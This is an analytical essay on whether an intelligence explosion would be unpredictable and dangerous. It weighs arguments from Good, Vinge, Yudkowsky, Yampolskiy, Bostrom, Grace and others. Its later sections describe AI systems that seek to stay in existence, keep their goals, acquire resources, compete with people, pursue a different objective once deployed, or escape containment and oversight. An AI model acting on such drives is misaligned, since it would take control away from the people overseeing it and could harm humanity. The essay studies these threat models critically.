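# Whether an intelligence explosion would be unpredictable and dangerous for humanity

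## What an intelligence explosion is, and the two claims made about it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical future in which AI systems speed up AI progress so sharply that advances which would otherwise take years arrive within months or less. People usually make two claims about it. One is that nobody could foresee its effects once it spread through science and the economy. The other is that it would therefore be dangerous for humanity. Many people treat these as one claim, but it is possible to believe either without the other.

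### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The British mathematician I. J. Good coined the term "intelligence explosion". *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

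Writers who quote this passage usually leave out the condition, as an article in Gizmodo noted. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), for example, ends the quotation just before it. Without the condition, Good seems to promise that machines will do all further inventing for us, but he made that promise depend on a problem he did not solve. The worry about control was older than his paper. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected machines to surpass human powers and at some stage to take control.

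Good answered two objections. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television that nobody would bother to build a machine as clever as a person, since it is easier to produce a human brain by having a child. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would not be worth building, but thought that if anyone could build one, twice the money would probably buy an ultraintelligent one. The other objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually, by acquiring new equipment, until nobody would recognise it.

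### The 2026 definition

Good started from a machine that beats everyone at everything, but more recent writers think much less is needed to start the process. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define the explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. The paper has more than twenty authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern neural-network research, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. In their view, the process requires only systems that are good at AI research and development (R&D). Companies may well automate this work before most other jobs because it is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success.

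In an intelligence explosion, better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems. Chan and colleagues estimate how large that workforce could be. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) per day. In one set of tests, a model generated about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher up to a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 20 million researcher-equivalents, which Chan and colleagues say could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate relies on the large assumption that AI systems of expert ability would cost no more to run than today's.

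The point at which fast progress becomes an intelligence explosion is hard to define. Chan and colleagues concede that nobody has yet worked out a precise test, and Davidson and colleagues decline to set a threshold. If progress ran twice as fast as before, two years' worth would take twelve months, which could loosely be called years compressed into months. At ten times the old pace, a year's worth would take about five weeks, and few people would dispute calling that an explosion.

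### Three feedback loops

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three loops through which AI can improve AI. The loops differ in what the AI systems work on and how long each cycle takes.

In the software loop, AI systems improve the algorithms, the training data and the methods for refining a model after its main training. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months. Refining an existing model takes much less time. In the chip technology loop, AI systems take over the research and design work of firms such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which makes them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. New designs can go into production within weeks, but matching the stock of chips already in use would take about a year by the authors' rough estimate. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run the factories. A new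 chip factory takes years to build.

Software is the fastest loop because an improved system can immediately start on the next improvement, without waiting for anything to be manufactured. Davidson and colleagues also expect AI to automate this loop first, because AI companies can observe their own workflows and generate the data they need to automate them. Chip research depends more on specialised knowledge that passes from master to apprentice, and its experiments need physical equipment. Chip production needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed slowly.

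Chan and colleagues list four things that limit how fast AI can improve, even through software alone: new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out; experiments need computing power and training needs data; some tasks may resist automation and hold up the rest; and some steps, especially long training runs, take time. Working out whether the feedback loop can overcome these limits requires mathematical models, as well as data that AI companies mostly keep private.

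Davidson and colleagues argue that even a software loop too weak to cause an explosion alone could cause one together with better chips, or with better chips and many more of them. They also estimate how far each loop could go before it hit physical limits. Software could raise effective computing power (computing power adjusted for how well the software uses it) by about 13 factors of ten, chip technology by a further 6 and chip production by a further 5. These estimates extend recent trends a very long way, so the numbers themselves deserve little trust, but they support Davidson and colleagues' point that the fastest loop, software, may also have the most room to improve.

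How an intelligence explosion happens matters for both claims. A software intelligence explosion, one that runs on existing chips, could take place largely inside a few companies, which use their newest systems internally before anyone else sees them. Davidson and colleagues expect it to concentrate power among the owners of the chips and algorithms. An explosion that required new factories would give the rest of the world years of warning and spread power across more countries.

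### Neighbouring terms

Three other terms often stand in for "intelligence explosion", and each means something different.

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. Some writers reserve the term for the end point of this process. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses it to mean a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and says it has not reached that point. In the wider sense, the process has begun. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's research in 2026. It concluded that AI was responsible for most of a recent speed-up there, with human researchers still in control, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).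 METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check this conclusion. Recursive self-improvement need not end in an explosion. If each improvement makes the next one sufficiently harder to find, the process continues at an ordinary pace or fades.

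A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. Good's "ultraintelligent machine" is an older name for much the same thing. An intelligence explosion might stop short of superintelligence. Chan and colleagues consider it possible that AI will become superhuman in fields such as mathematics and hacking long before it is superhuman in general. Superintelligence could also arrive without an explosion, after decades of steady work by people.

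The technological singularity has two meanings. In futurism, it is a point past which present models of human affairs fail. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, held that superhuman intelligence is its essence, and argued that people living before it cannot foresee what comes after it. In mathematics, the relevant kind of singularity is a curve that goes to infinity in finite time. Suppose AI ability doubles in one year, again in the next six months, again in three, and so on. The intervals add up to two years, so by then ability has doubled infinitely many times. Some equations for AI progress behave this way. Chan and colleagues point out that real AI progress cannot, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. The futurist meaning has a different problem, which is that it includes unpredictability by definition, while "intelligence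 explosion" means only that AI progress becomes very fast.

### The argument in four premises

With the terms apart, the case for danger from unpredictability reads as follows.

1. AI improves AI ever faster.
2. The result spreads through science and the economy.
3. Nobody can foresee what follows.
4. What nobody can foresee is dangerous.

Therefore an intelligence explosion would be dangerous for humanity.

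Different evidence bears on each premise. Premise 1 can be assessed with mathematical models of the feedback loop and measurements of how much research AI systems already do. Premise 2 can be assessed with economic models and the history of earlier technologies, many of which took decades to change how people worked. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. The evidence on premise 3 includes philosophical arguments about whether a weaker mind can foresee what a stronger one will do, as well as the record of forecasts and expert surveys. Premise 4 requires an argument about what ignorance implies, evidence of how AI systems behave when their makers lose track of them, and a theory of how to choose when nobody can put well-founded probabilities on the outcomes.

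Sceptics dispute different parts of the argument. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, on his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith describes several who doubt premise 1. They include Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose economic model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. Smith himself now doubts that the explosion is the right thing to argue about.

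### Three ways of being unpredictable

Premise 3 is less clear than it looks, because "nobody can foresee" may refer to the means, the outcome or the timing.

A system is unpredictable in means if we cannot predict which actions it will take, even if we know what it will achieve. A taxi passenger in an unfamiliar city does not know which streets the driver will choose, but she knows where she will get out. Good had this kind of ignorance in mind when he wrote of machines designed by ultraintelligent machines, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

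An event is unpredictable in outcome if one cannot say what state of the world will result. A family moving to another town may know the date, the removal firm and the new address but have no idea what their life there will be like in ten years. Good expected the explosion to transform society in "an unimaginable way", which is a claim about outcome.

Unpredictable timing means not knowing when a change will come or how fast it will go. The owner of an old boiler can be sure that it will fail without knowing when. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and he was wrong. Better data has not removed the problem. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that small changes in how fast an exponential trend accelerates can shift the predicted dates dramatically.

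The taxi passenger can accept not knowing the route because she and the driver agree on the destination. Good's condition of docility would give people similar assurance about a machine. If they could be sure what it was aiming at, and that they could correct it, they could roughly predict the outcome without understanding many of its methods. Without that assurance, their ignorance of its methods would leave them unable to predict the outcome. Uncertainty about timing does a different harm, since it leaves people unsure how long they have to prepare. The argument therefore requires premise 3 to be about outcomes, and evidence that experts disagree over dates does not establish it.

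### Why premise 4 needs its own support

Even if nobody could predict the outcome of an intelligence explosion, that would not show it is dangerous, because an unforeseen outcome may turn out well. Good called the coming change unimaginable, but in the same paper he wrote that the survival of man depended on building the machine early. He put its worth at a "megakeynes", a million times the value to the world of the economist John Maynard Keynes, and remarked that "the sign is uncertain". An effect that could be hugely good or hugely bad deserves close attention, but calling it a danger requires a further claim, for example that the bad outcomes are more numerous or much worse than the good ones, or that nobody could undo a mistake.

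Most people who think the danger is grave give further reasons for it. The Singularity Institute, an early research group on AI risk, said it did not know when the explosion would come or whether it would go well. Its separate reason for worry was that human survival requires scarce resources, for which AI systems might compete. Chan and colleagues name three risks: that AI abilities outpace society's capacity to adapt, that people lose control of AI systems, and that whoever commands the strongest systems escapes the usual checks on power. These are all predictions, though uncertain ones. So whether premise 3 is true does not settle whether an intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

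By late 2026 AI systems were doing much of the work of AI research. Chan and colleagues judged in September that the gains had not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, though newer systems were probably approaching it. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that in November Anthropic declared it had met its own warning threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress, based on models it expected to build rather than those it had. In December Michael Sellitto, a policy head at Anthropic, said that without intervention models might train their successors with no human oversight "maybe as early as next year" (Rediff, *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement*, 2026).

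## Why a weaker mind might be unable to foresee a stronger one

The philosophical case for premise 3, that nobody can foresee what follows an intelligence explosion, is that if systems much cleverer than us shape the future, we may be unable to work out what they will do. The idea began with a novelist's trouble with his plots, and later writers tried to turn it into a proof.

### Vinge's opaque wall

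Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge described this as a general problem for writers who extrapolate from real science. They could once place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now "felt an opaque wall across the future" and saw it getting closer.

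The word "singularity" predates Vinge's essay. Vinge quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who in 1958 recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, about the ever faster progress of technology. This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. Ordinary progress, however fast, might leave people too little time to keep up, but it would give no reason to think they could not understand it.

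Vinge argued by analogy. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection allows, whereas humans can try things out in their heads, and he expected superhuman minds to differ from us as much as we differ from animals. He distinguished a mind like ours that runs faster ("weak superhumanity") from a better kind of mind ("strong superhumanity"), and doubted that a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years would reach any human insight. People could in principle follow the reasoning of a fast human-like mind if they had its records and enough time, so Vinge's claim that we couldn't foresee the future requires strong superhumanity.

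Vinge admitted that he had only analogies for what would happen after the singularity. But he also made predictions about it, for example that strongly superhuman beings would communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech allows, so he did not treat that future as completely unpredictable. His evidence from fiction is also limited. A novelist may fail to invent what a genius would say and do while still knowing that the genius wins in the end, and a forecaster might need to predict only the outcome.

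### Predicting a better player

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, made the idea more precise with a chess example. In *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), he imagines a game against the former world champion Garry Kasparov.

1. Suppose a weaker player could predict exactly where a stronger player would move in any position.
2. On her own turn, she could ask where the stronger player would move in her place, and make that move.
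3. She would then play at least as well as the stronger player.
4. But she is the weaker player, so she cannot predict all of the stronger player's moves.

*Vinge's Principle*, an article on Arbital, a reference site that Yudkowsky helped to found, generalises this to any domain too complicated for perfect play. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, had to give up the ability to predict its moves to build something that played better than they did.

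The principle does not hold in tic-tac-toe, where most people can learn perfect play, and it covers only prediction without a machine's help. A reader of the Arbital article objected that a person could predict every move Deep Blue makes by working through its calculations on paper. This would work in theory but take impossibly long. A second computer running a copy of the program could do it quickly, and a developer can run a copy of an AI system to see what it does before letting the original act. This test helps to the extent that it matches the situation the original will meet.

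The argument only rules out predicting every move. A weaker player might foresee nine moves in ten and lose because of the tenth. Yudkowsky, who says he plays about two games a year, can still guess that Kasparov is more likely to open with his king's pawn than with his king's knight's pawn, and that Kasparov will not leave himself open to immediate checkmate. Somebody who knew nothing about chess could give each of 37 legal moves a probability of 1 in 37. Those probabilities would accurately reflect that person's ignorance but would not be very useful, and every bit of chess knowledge would improve them. So our ignorance of what a stronger mind will do is a matter of degree.

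### Surprising moves and a predictable result

Yudkowsky mainly argues that someone who can't predict a player's moves can still predict the result of the game. He imagines writing down, for every chess position, how likely he thinks each of Kasparov's possible moves is. A computer then plays by choosing moves at random with those probabilities. On every turn, Yudkowsky is exactly as uncertain about the computer's next move as he would be about Kasparov's. Yet he would easily beat the computer, and Kasparov would easily beat him. A move he thought unlikely is probably a blunder if the computer makes it, but if Kasparov makes it, he has probably seen something that Yudkowsky missed.

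The same beliefs about each move can go with opposite beliefs about the result because nobody can calculate all the ways a game might continue. If Yudkowsky could, his probabilities for the moves would determine his probabilities for the result. Since he cannot, he relies on knowing that Kasparov chooses his moves to win and is very good at it. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* gives this state its name. As an agent gets smarter, we become less sure of its actions and surer of their final result.

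The rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, which chess federations use, puts numbers on this. A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. If the stronger player's rating is d points higher, the formula gives that player's average score per game:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Under the Elo formula, two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. The stronger player's expected score rises to about 0.76 with a gap of 200 points, 0.91 with 400, and 0.99 with 800. The formula uses only the ratings, not the positions or moves. As the gap widens, the winner becomes easier to predict from the ratings, even though the weaker player gets worse at predicting the stronger one's moves.

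In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city unfamiliar to Yudkowsky. To predict that he will reach the airport, he needs to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the city. He does not need to know the route, or even where the journey starts.

One reader who commented on *Belief in Intelligence* thought Yudkowsky made this sound more mysterious than it is. If we set a thermostat to 20°C, we can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will come on. The same is true of anything that keeps correcting its course towards a target. I think the reader was right, and that we can predict the result because we know the target and trust the mechanism. Someone who could not see the thermostat's setting would not know how warm the room would get, however well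 the thermostat worked.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, presents the argument as a formal result. His paper *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) defines unpredictability as the inability to predict exactly and reliably which steps an intelligent system will take to achieve its final goals, even if those goals are known.

Yampolskiy's proof is by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence. That person could then make the same decisions, and would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false. He repeated the definition and the proof a year later in *On Controllability of AI* (2020).

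The proof shows that a person will fail to predict some of the stronger mind's decisions, but not how many or how important they are, because the contradiction arises only if she can predict every one. Yampolskiy grants that people could still predict better than chance. He suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence, but this does not follow from the proof. In chess, a wider gap in skill makes the stronger player's moves harder to predict, but not the result of the game.

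It is also doubtful that predicting an agent's decisions requires being as smart as the agent. A patient who has seen the same doctor about twenty sore throats can probably predict the prescription, but she could not practise medicine. She is relying on a pattern, which would not help with a disease new to both of them. Yampolskiy's argument is more convincing in new domains, where he says unpredictability is most pronounced. But it compares a superintelligence with one person, and does not cover groups of people with records, instruments and other AI systems to help them.

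Yampolskiy accepts that outcomes can be easier to predict than actions. Deep Blue's developers did not know its next move, but they knew it would play to win. However, he adds that there are countless ways to reach any desirable state of the world, and he thinks most of them are unsafe or have bad side effects. A passenger who asks to reach the airport on time might predict the arrival, but not that the driver would injure people by cutting through a crowded park. So if a system's methods affect things outside its goal, people who do not know its methods cannot predict the full outcome. This problem does not arise in chess, because a move changes only the board.

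### Rice's theorem

Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 and which other writers have made central to their case. It concerns properties of a program's behavior, rather than its code, that some programs have and others lack, such as never deleting a file. Rice proved that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether that program has such a property.

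No program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever delete a file. If such a checker existed, we could take any program A that only does calculations and write a new program that runs A and deletes a file once A finishes. The new program would delete a file if and only if A finishes, so the checker could determine whether A finishes or runs for ever. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this for every A.

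Rice's theorem rules out a method that works on all programs, but it does not imply that any particular program is unpredictable. Anyone who reads a two-line program that prints the date and stops can see that it will not delete any files. Programmers who need guarantees write their programs in restricted forms that they can check. The theorem applies to payroll software as much as to a superintelligence, so it gives no reason to think that cleverer programs are harder to predict than stupid ones.

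Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, make the same distinction for AI. They accept that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI system always satisfies a given test of what people want, but argue that developers can build particular systems that provably do. In one design, the model runs for a limited number of steps, then a program tests its output and replaces any output that fails with a harmless default. The whole system then always passes, whatever happens inside the model. They acknowledge that an AI agent running in an open-ended loop might never stop to have its output tested, so its designers must force it to stop, and that the main difficulty is writing the test.

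Matthew Fox, a physicist at the University of Colorado, doubts even the general claim. Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) had used computability theory to argue that nobody could guarantee the containment of a superintelligence. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) uses a different formalism and concludes that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine is, for example, moral or contained. Fox therefore holds that it may be possible to decide such questions.

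On the other side, Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, considers a system that rewrites itself, which is much closer to an intelligence explosion. He allows that one can in principle check a fixed, finite system at one moment, though this may take impractically long. But he argues that no algorithm can determine, from a system being safe now, whether it will still be safe after it next changes itself. He thinks a second AI as supervisor would not help, because any supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself be a general AI and need its own supervisor.

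Gumbau Mezquita's proof, in a single-author preprint, applies Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe under change. Like Rice's theorem, it rules out only a method that works for every system. Developers could still check each new version, or permit only changes that come with a proof of safety, which he regards as giving up some of the system's generality. Both options take time, and developers might not have enough if new versions arrived every few days, which would be a serious practical problem but not a logical impossibility.

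### What people could still predict

Several writers have replied to Vinge that people can predict a good deal about a world with superintelligence without predicting what any superintelligence will do.

Some of these predictions come from physics. Fox writes that no machine, however intelligent, will break the laws of physics or compute what no computer can compute. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy quotes, thought it "ridiculous" to claim that nobody could make useful predictions, since physical law at least excludes some possibilities. He still expected predictions to become much less reliable. But the laws of physics allow very different outcomes, including a world where everyone lives in comfort and one where everyone is dead.

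Goals and incentives narrow the possibilities further. In a comment on Vinge that Yampolskiy also quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if several independent agents compete, economic reasoning should predict some of their behaviour. He also argued that a superintelligence would have the technology to make the world fit its values. Since people will create it, he reasoned, they should be able to influence those values, so one could predict the outcome just by listing the values that influential people are likely to hold at the time. This gives a fairly short list of possible futures, but predicting which one will happen requires knowing whose values will prevail. The argument also assumes that the builders can give a machine the values they intend, which is close to the condition Good attached to his "last invention".

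Other predictions concern aggregates. A physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without following any single molecule. Some physical processes are so complex that the only way to learn their exact future state is to run them step by step, but Israeli and Goldenfeld, whom Yampolskiy cites, found that some of these are still predictable at a coarser scale. Economists similarly predict the behaviour of a market without knowing what each customer will buy. The method works best when there are many small, independent actions, so that the unusual ones cancel out. It would fail if a single system could change the whole world with one decision, or if millions of copies of the same model all made the same unusual choice.

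### How far the chess case carries over

In chess, the rules set the players' goals and a fixed list of legal moves, and the players' ratings come from thousands of past games. An intelligence explosion would have no equivalent rules or ratings.

If we know that a system is very capable but don't know its goal, we can predict only that it will probably achieve that goal. We can predict from Kasparov's rating that he will probably win, but not what he will do with the prize money. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they wrote the criterion themselves. But Melo and colleagues describe how a trained model might pursue the intended objective during training and a different one once in use.

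Arbital suggests a partial remedy. If people found a well-designed alien machine full of superconducting cables, they could guess that it moved energy around efficiently without knowing what the energy was for. The thesis of instrumental convergence holds that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, so we might be surer of a system's intermediate steps than of its goal. We could also expect a system to keep producing the kinds of results its past actions have produced. But different goals can lead to the same behaviour for a long time, then to different behaviour when circumstances change.

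The real world also lacks a game's fixed rules, which makes a stronger mind harder to foresee. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that even a tic-tac-toe program runs on a physical machine. If the program could somehow turn its circuits into a radio and pay a bystander to punch its opponent, perfect play on the board would not protect the opponent. The article also imagines showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone in the 11th century who wants a cooler house. He would understand running cold river water over the surfaces, but even with the sketch he would not see why the air conditioner worked. A beaten chess player can usually review the game and see how she lost. Someone facing a superintelligence might not be able to do even that. Still, if the 11th-century householder had good reason to trust the builder, he could predict a cool house without understanding the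 machine.

Real life also involves more luck than chess. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives pinball as an example of a task so difficult that no intelligent being could do it well. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* argues that errors in any forecast build up the further ahead it looks, so that past a certain point extra intelligence is of limited benefit. This would limit what a superintelligence could achieve, which may be reassuring, but it would also make the result harder for outsiders to predict, because the stronger side does not reliably win when luck plays a large part.

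An intelligence explosion might also produce several systems of similar ability, working for rival companies or governments. The Elo formula gives two players with the same rating an expected score of 0.5 each, however good they are. Similarly, we could know the goals of every system and still not know which would prevail.

Finally, "outcome" means something narrower in chess than it does in premise 3. Yudkowsky can predict that Kasparov will win, but says he cannot predict the details of the final board. Whether people would do well after an intelligence explosion could be one of those details. If the strongest systems aimed partly at human welfare, predicting their success would also mean predicting that people would be all right. Otherwise, someone could predict their success without knowing whether people would survive.

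The gap in intelligence is therefore a strong reason to expect the stronger mind's methods to be unpredictable, at least in any domain too complex for perfect play, but a much weaker reason to expect an unpredictable outcome. If a single system had a known goal that included everything people care about, greater intelligence would make the outcome easier to predict, the opposite of what Vinge feared. Premise 3 needs further evidence that the systems' goals would be unknown, that their methods would have large side effects, or that several of them would compete on equal terms.

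## Whether what cannot be foreseen is therefore dangerous

Suppose premise 3 is true, and nobody can say what the world would be like after an intelligence explosion. According to premise 4, this unpredictability is enough to make the explosion dangerous. But the case for danger may also need claims about what AI systems would aim at or how much change a society can cope with.

### The symmetry objection

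If we know nothing about an outcome, we have no more reason to expect it to be bad than good. A letter from an unknown sender could contain a bill or a cheque, and the recipient's ignorance gives her no reason to expect the bill. By the same reasoning, ignorance about an intelligence explosion gives us as much reason for hope as for fear.

Some arithmetic shows what this objection assumes. Let p be the probability of a good outcome, G the amount gained if it happens, and L the amount lost if the bad outcome happens instead:

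expected value = p × G − (1 − p) × L

If a good and a bad outcome are equally likely, and the gain from one equals the loss from the other, the expected value is zero. But not knowing which outcome will happen does not make the gain and the loss equal. If the bad outcome were human extinction and the good one a richer and healthier version of today's world, the loss might be far larger than the gain, and even odds would be a terrible bet.

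Even odds of disaster would also be dangerous in the ordinary sense of the word. Nobody would call an aircraft safe if it crashed on half its flights. So anyone who uses the objection to deny the danger has to claim that ignorance justifies no probability at all, but then it does not justify calling the explosion safe either. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer makes this last point in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), where he argues that nobody can assert that recursive self-improvement is safe as long as people do not understand its risks.

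Conitzer's conclusion is weaker than premise 4. A walker who cannot identify a mushroom has a good reason not to eat it, but no evidence that it is poisonous. What she should do depends on the rules for choosing under ignorance, and is a separate question from whether the mushroom would hurt her.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

Philosophers call a closely related problem cluelessness. James Lenman raised it in 2000 as an objection to consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. In his example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman on a whim, and a hundred generations later one of her descendants is Adolf Hitler. Almost any act may have effects over the centuries that outweigh everything the person who did it foresaw. Lenman argued that if only consequences matter, we have hardly any idea which acts are right.

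Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher who later co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, distinguished simple from complex cluelessness in 2016. In simple cluelessness, the unforeseeable effects of an act cancel out, so you can decide by looking at the foreseeable ones. Suppose you help an old woman across the road. This may delay a driver, who gets home later and conceives a different child, who might grow up to be a tyrant. But walking past might just as easily lead to a tyrant, and for every other such story there is an equally likely one with the opposite result.

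In complex cluelessness, we have specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects, and those reasons are not symmetrical. Paying for mosquito nets saves children from malaria, but it also changes how many people live in a region, which might help its economy or strain its land. These effects may not cancel out, and there is no agreed way to weigh them.

An intelligence explosion would be a simple case, as the symmetry objection assumes, if we knew only that something very large would happen. But we have particular reasons to expect benefits, such as cures for diseases, and particular reasons to expect harm, such as competition between people and machines for resources. This makes it a complex case, and we can't conclude that the good and bad possibilities balance, or that the bad ones outweigh the good, without examining those reasons.

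Conitzer saw how hard this is at an event organised in October 2026 by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. His working group had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to proceed with recursive self-improvement. The suggestions ranged from fixing computer security weaknesses to making sure that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks the members disagreed so much because they were imagining different outcomes.

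In the mildest outcome, AI hacks systems and proves theorems far better than today but stays mostly inside computers. In a more drastic one, it runs factories and robots for its own purposes, but people can still understand its reasoning. In the most extreme, people can no longer understand what is happening, and Conitzer compares them to a dog whose owner asks it whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. He does not know how anyone would show which of these outcomes is most likely.

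### Goals that leave no room for people

One reason to expect harm from an unpredictable intelligence explosion is that people need air, water, food and a narrow range of temperatures. If something moved you to a random point in the solar system, you would almost certainly die, though nothing there is hostile to you. Even without knowing the purpose of a powerful process, we can say that it would probably harm people in the same way if it rearranged the Earth without regard for them.

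So it matters whether a superintelligence would have any regard for people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom addressed this in *Superintelligence* (2014) with his orthogonality thesis. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) summarises the thesis as saying that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goals, because intelligence is only a measure of how well an agent achieves the goals it has. Someone as clever as Einstein could, without contradiction, have the single goal in life of counting the blades of grass in a yard. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) restates the resulting worry that there is no special reason to expect a superintelligence to share our values.

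Some philosophers would dispute the thesis. David Hume held that reason alone does not give anyone goals, while Immanuel Kant held that reason itself imposes moral requirements. If Kant was right, a sufficiently rational machine might work out what is morally right and do it. *David Chalmers’ “The Singularity”*, a summary of the philosopher's paper, notes that people would then have less control over a machine's values. Such a machine would reassure only someone confident that the correct morality would treat people well.

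Even if the orthogonality thesis is true, it implies only that a clever machine with terrible goals is possible. Brundage points out that the designers of an AI control its motivations in a way that nobody controls a person's. To show that such a machine is likely, one needs a reason to think that its designers would fail to give it the goals they intended.

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave such a reason in his essay "Value is Fragile" (2009). He argued that human values have many parts, and that leaving just one out of a machine's goals could ruin the result. A machine that knew everything we want except that we dislike boredom might fill the future with one excellent moment repeated forever. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) supports part of this with evidence from psychology and neuroeconomics that human values are complex and hard to specify.

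Krakovna (2015), in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, reports the computer scientist Stuart Russell's explanation of why an omission from a system's goal could be so harmful. A system that optimises a target will often push anything the target leaves out to an extreme. For example, a farm manager who cares only about the weight of this year's wheat will drain the pond and cut down the orchard if that adds a single sack. The harder he tries, the more he will destroy, so greater ability would make a slightly wrong goal more harmful.

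### Goals that lead to the same means

Instrumental convergence, the thesis that almost any agent would find certain means useful whatever its goal, is another reason to expect harm from unknown goals. Steve Omohundro argued for it in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), and Bostrom developed it. Bostrom's list of these means includes staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. The machine that counts blades of grass can't count if someone switches it off, and it can check its count more thoroughly with more computers.

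People would be most likely to suffer from competition for resources. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines one agent that wants everything to be red and another that wants everything to be a cube. Both could get what they want if everything were a red cube, but if there is not enough energy for both projects, each has a reason to take it from the other. Krakovna compares people's position to that of animals whose habitats we destroy for raw materials, usually without ill will.

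If instrumental convergence is true, the symmetry objection fails for a wide range of goals, because we could expect that a system might compete with us without knowing what it wanted. But the thesis applies fully only to certain kinds of agent. Grace observes that someone who cares only about winning the timed chess game in front of her has no reason to build up a fortune for chess lessons. Similarly, a system whose goals end tomorrow would have little use for the world's resources.

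Grace also doubts that useful AI systems need to pursue goals so relentlessly. A household robot could follow a huge number of rules, such as raising its hands when it reaches the kitchen counter, and keep the house tidy without ever looking for new ways to make it tidier. She suggests that companies would often prefer such systems, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the firm's success in unforeseen ways. But companies also have a reason to want systems that pursue an objective over a long period, because they then don't have to pay people to plan the work.

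Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that more resources or continued operation could help a system do its task, but deny that every capable AI must therefore seek power. They also separate the steps between a system seeking resources and everyone dying, and evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. The system would have to get access to the physical world, its effects would have to spread, and people's attempts to stop it, survive it and recover would all have to fail. Even an unprecedented disaster might leave some people alive, because they live in many places and circumstances.

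### A predictable end

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the opposite view in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They claim that we can predict the outcome even though we cannot predict the path to it. This repeats Yudkowsky's argument about Kasparov, with humanity as the losing player.

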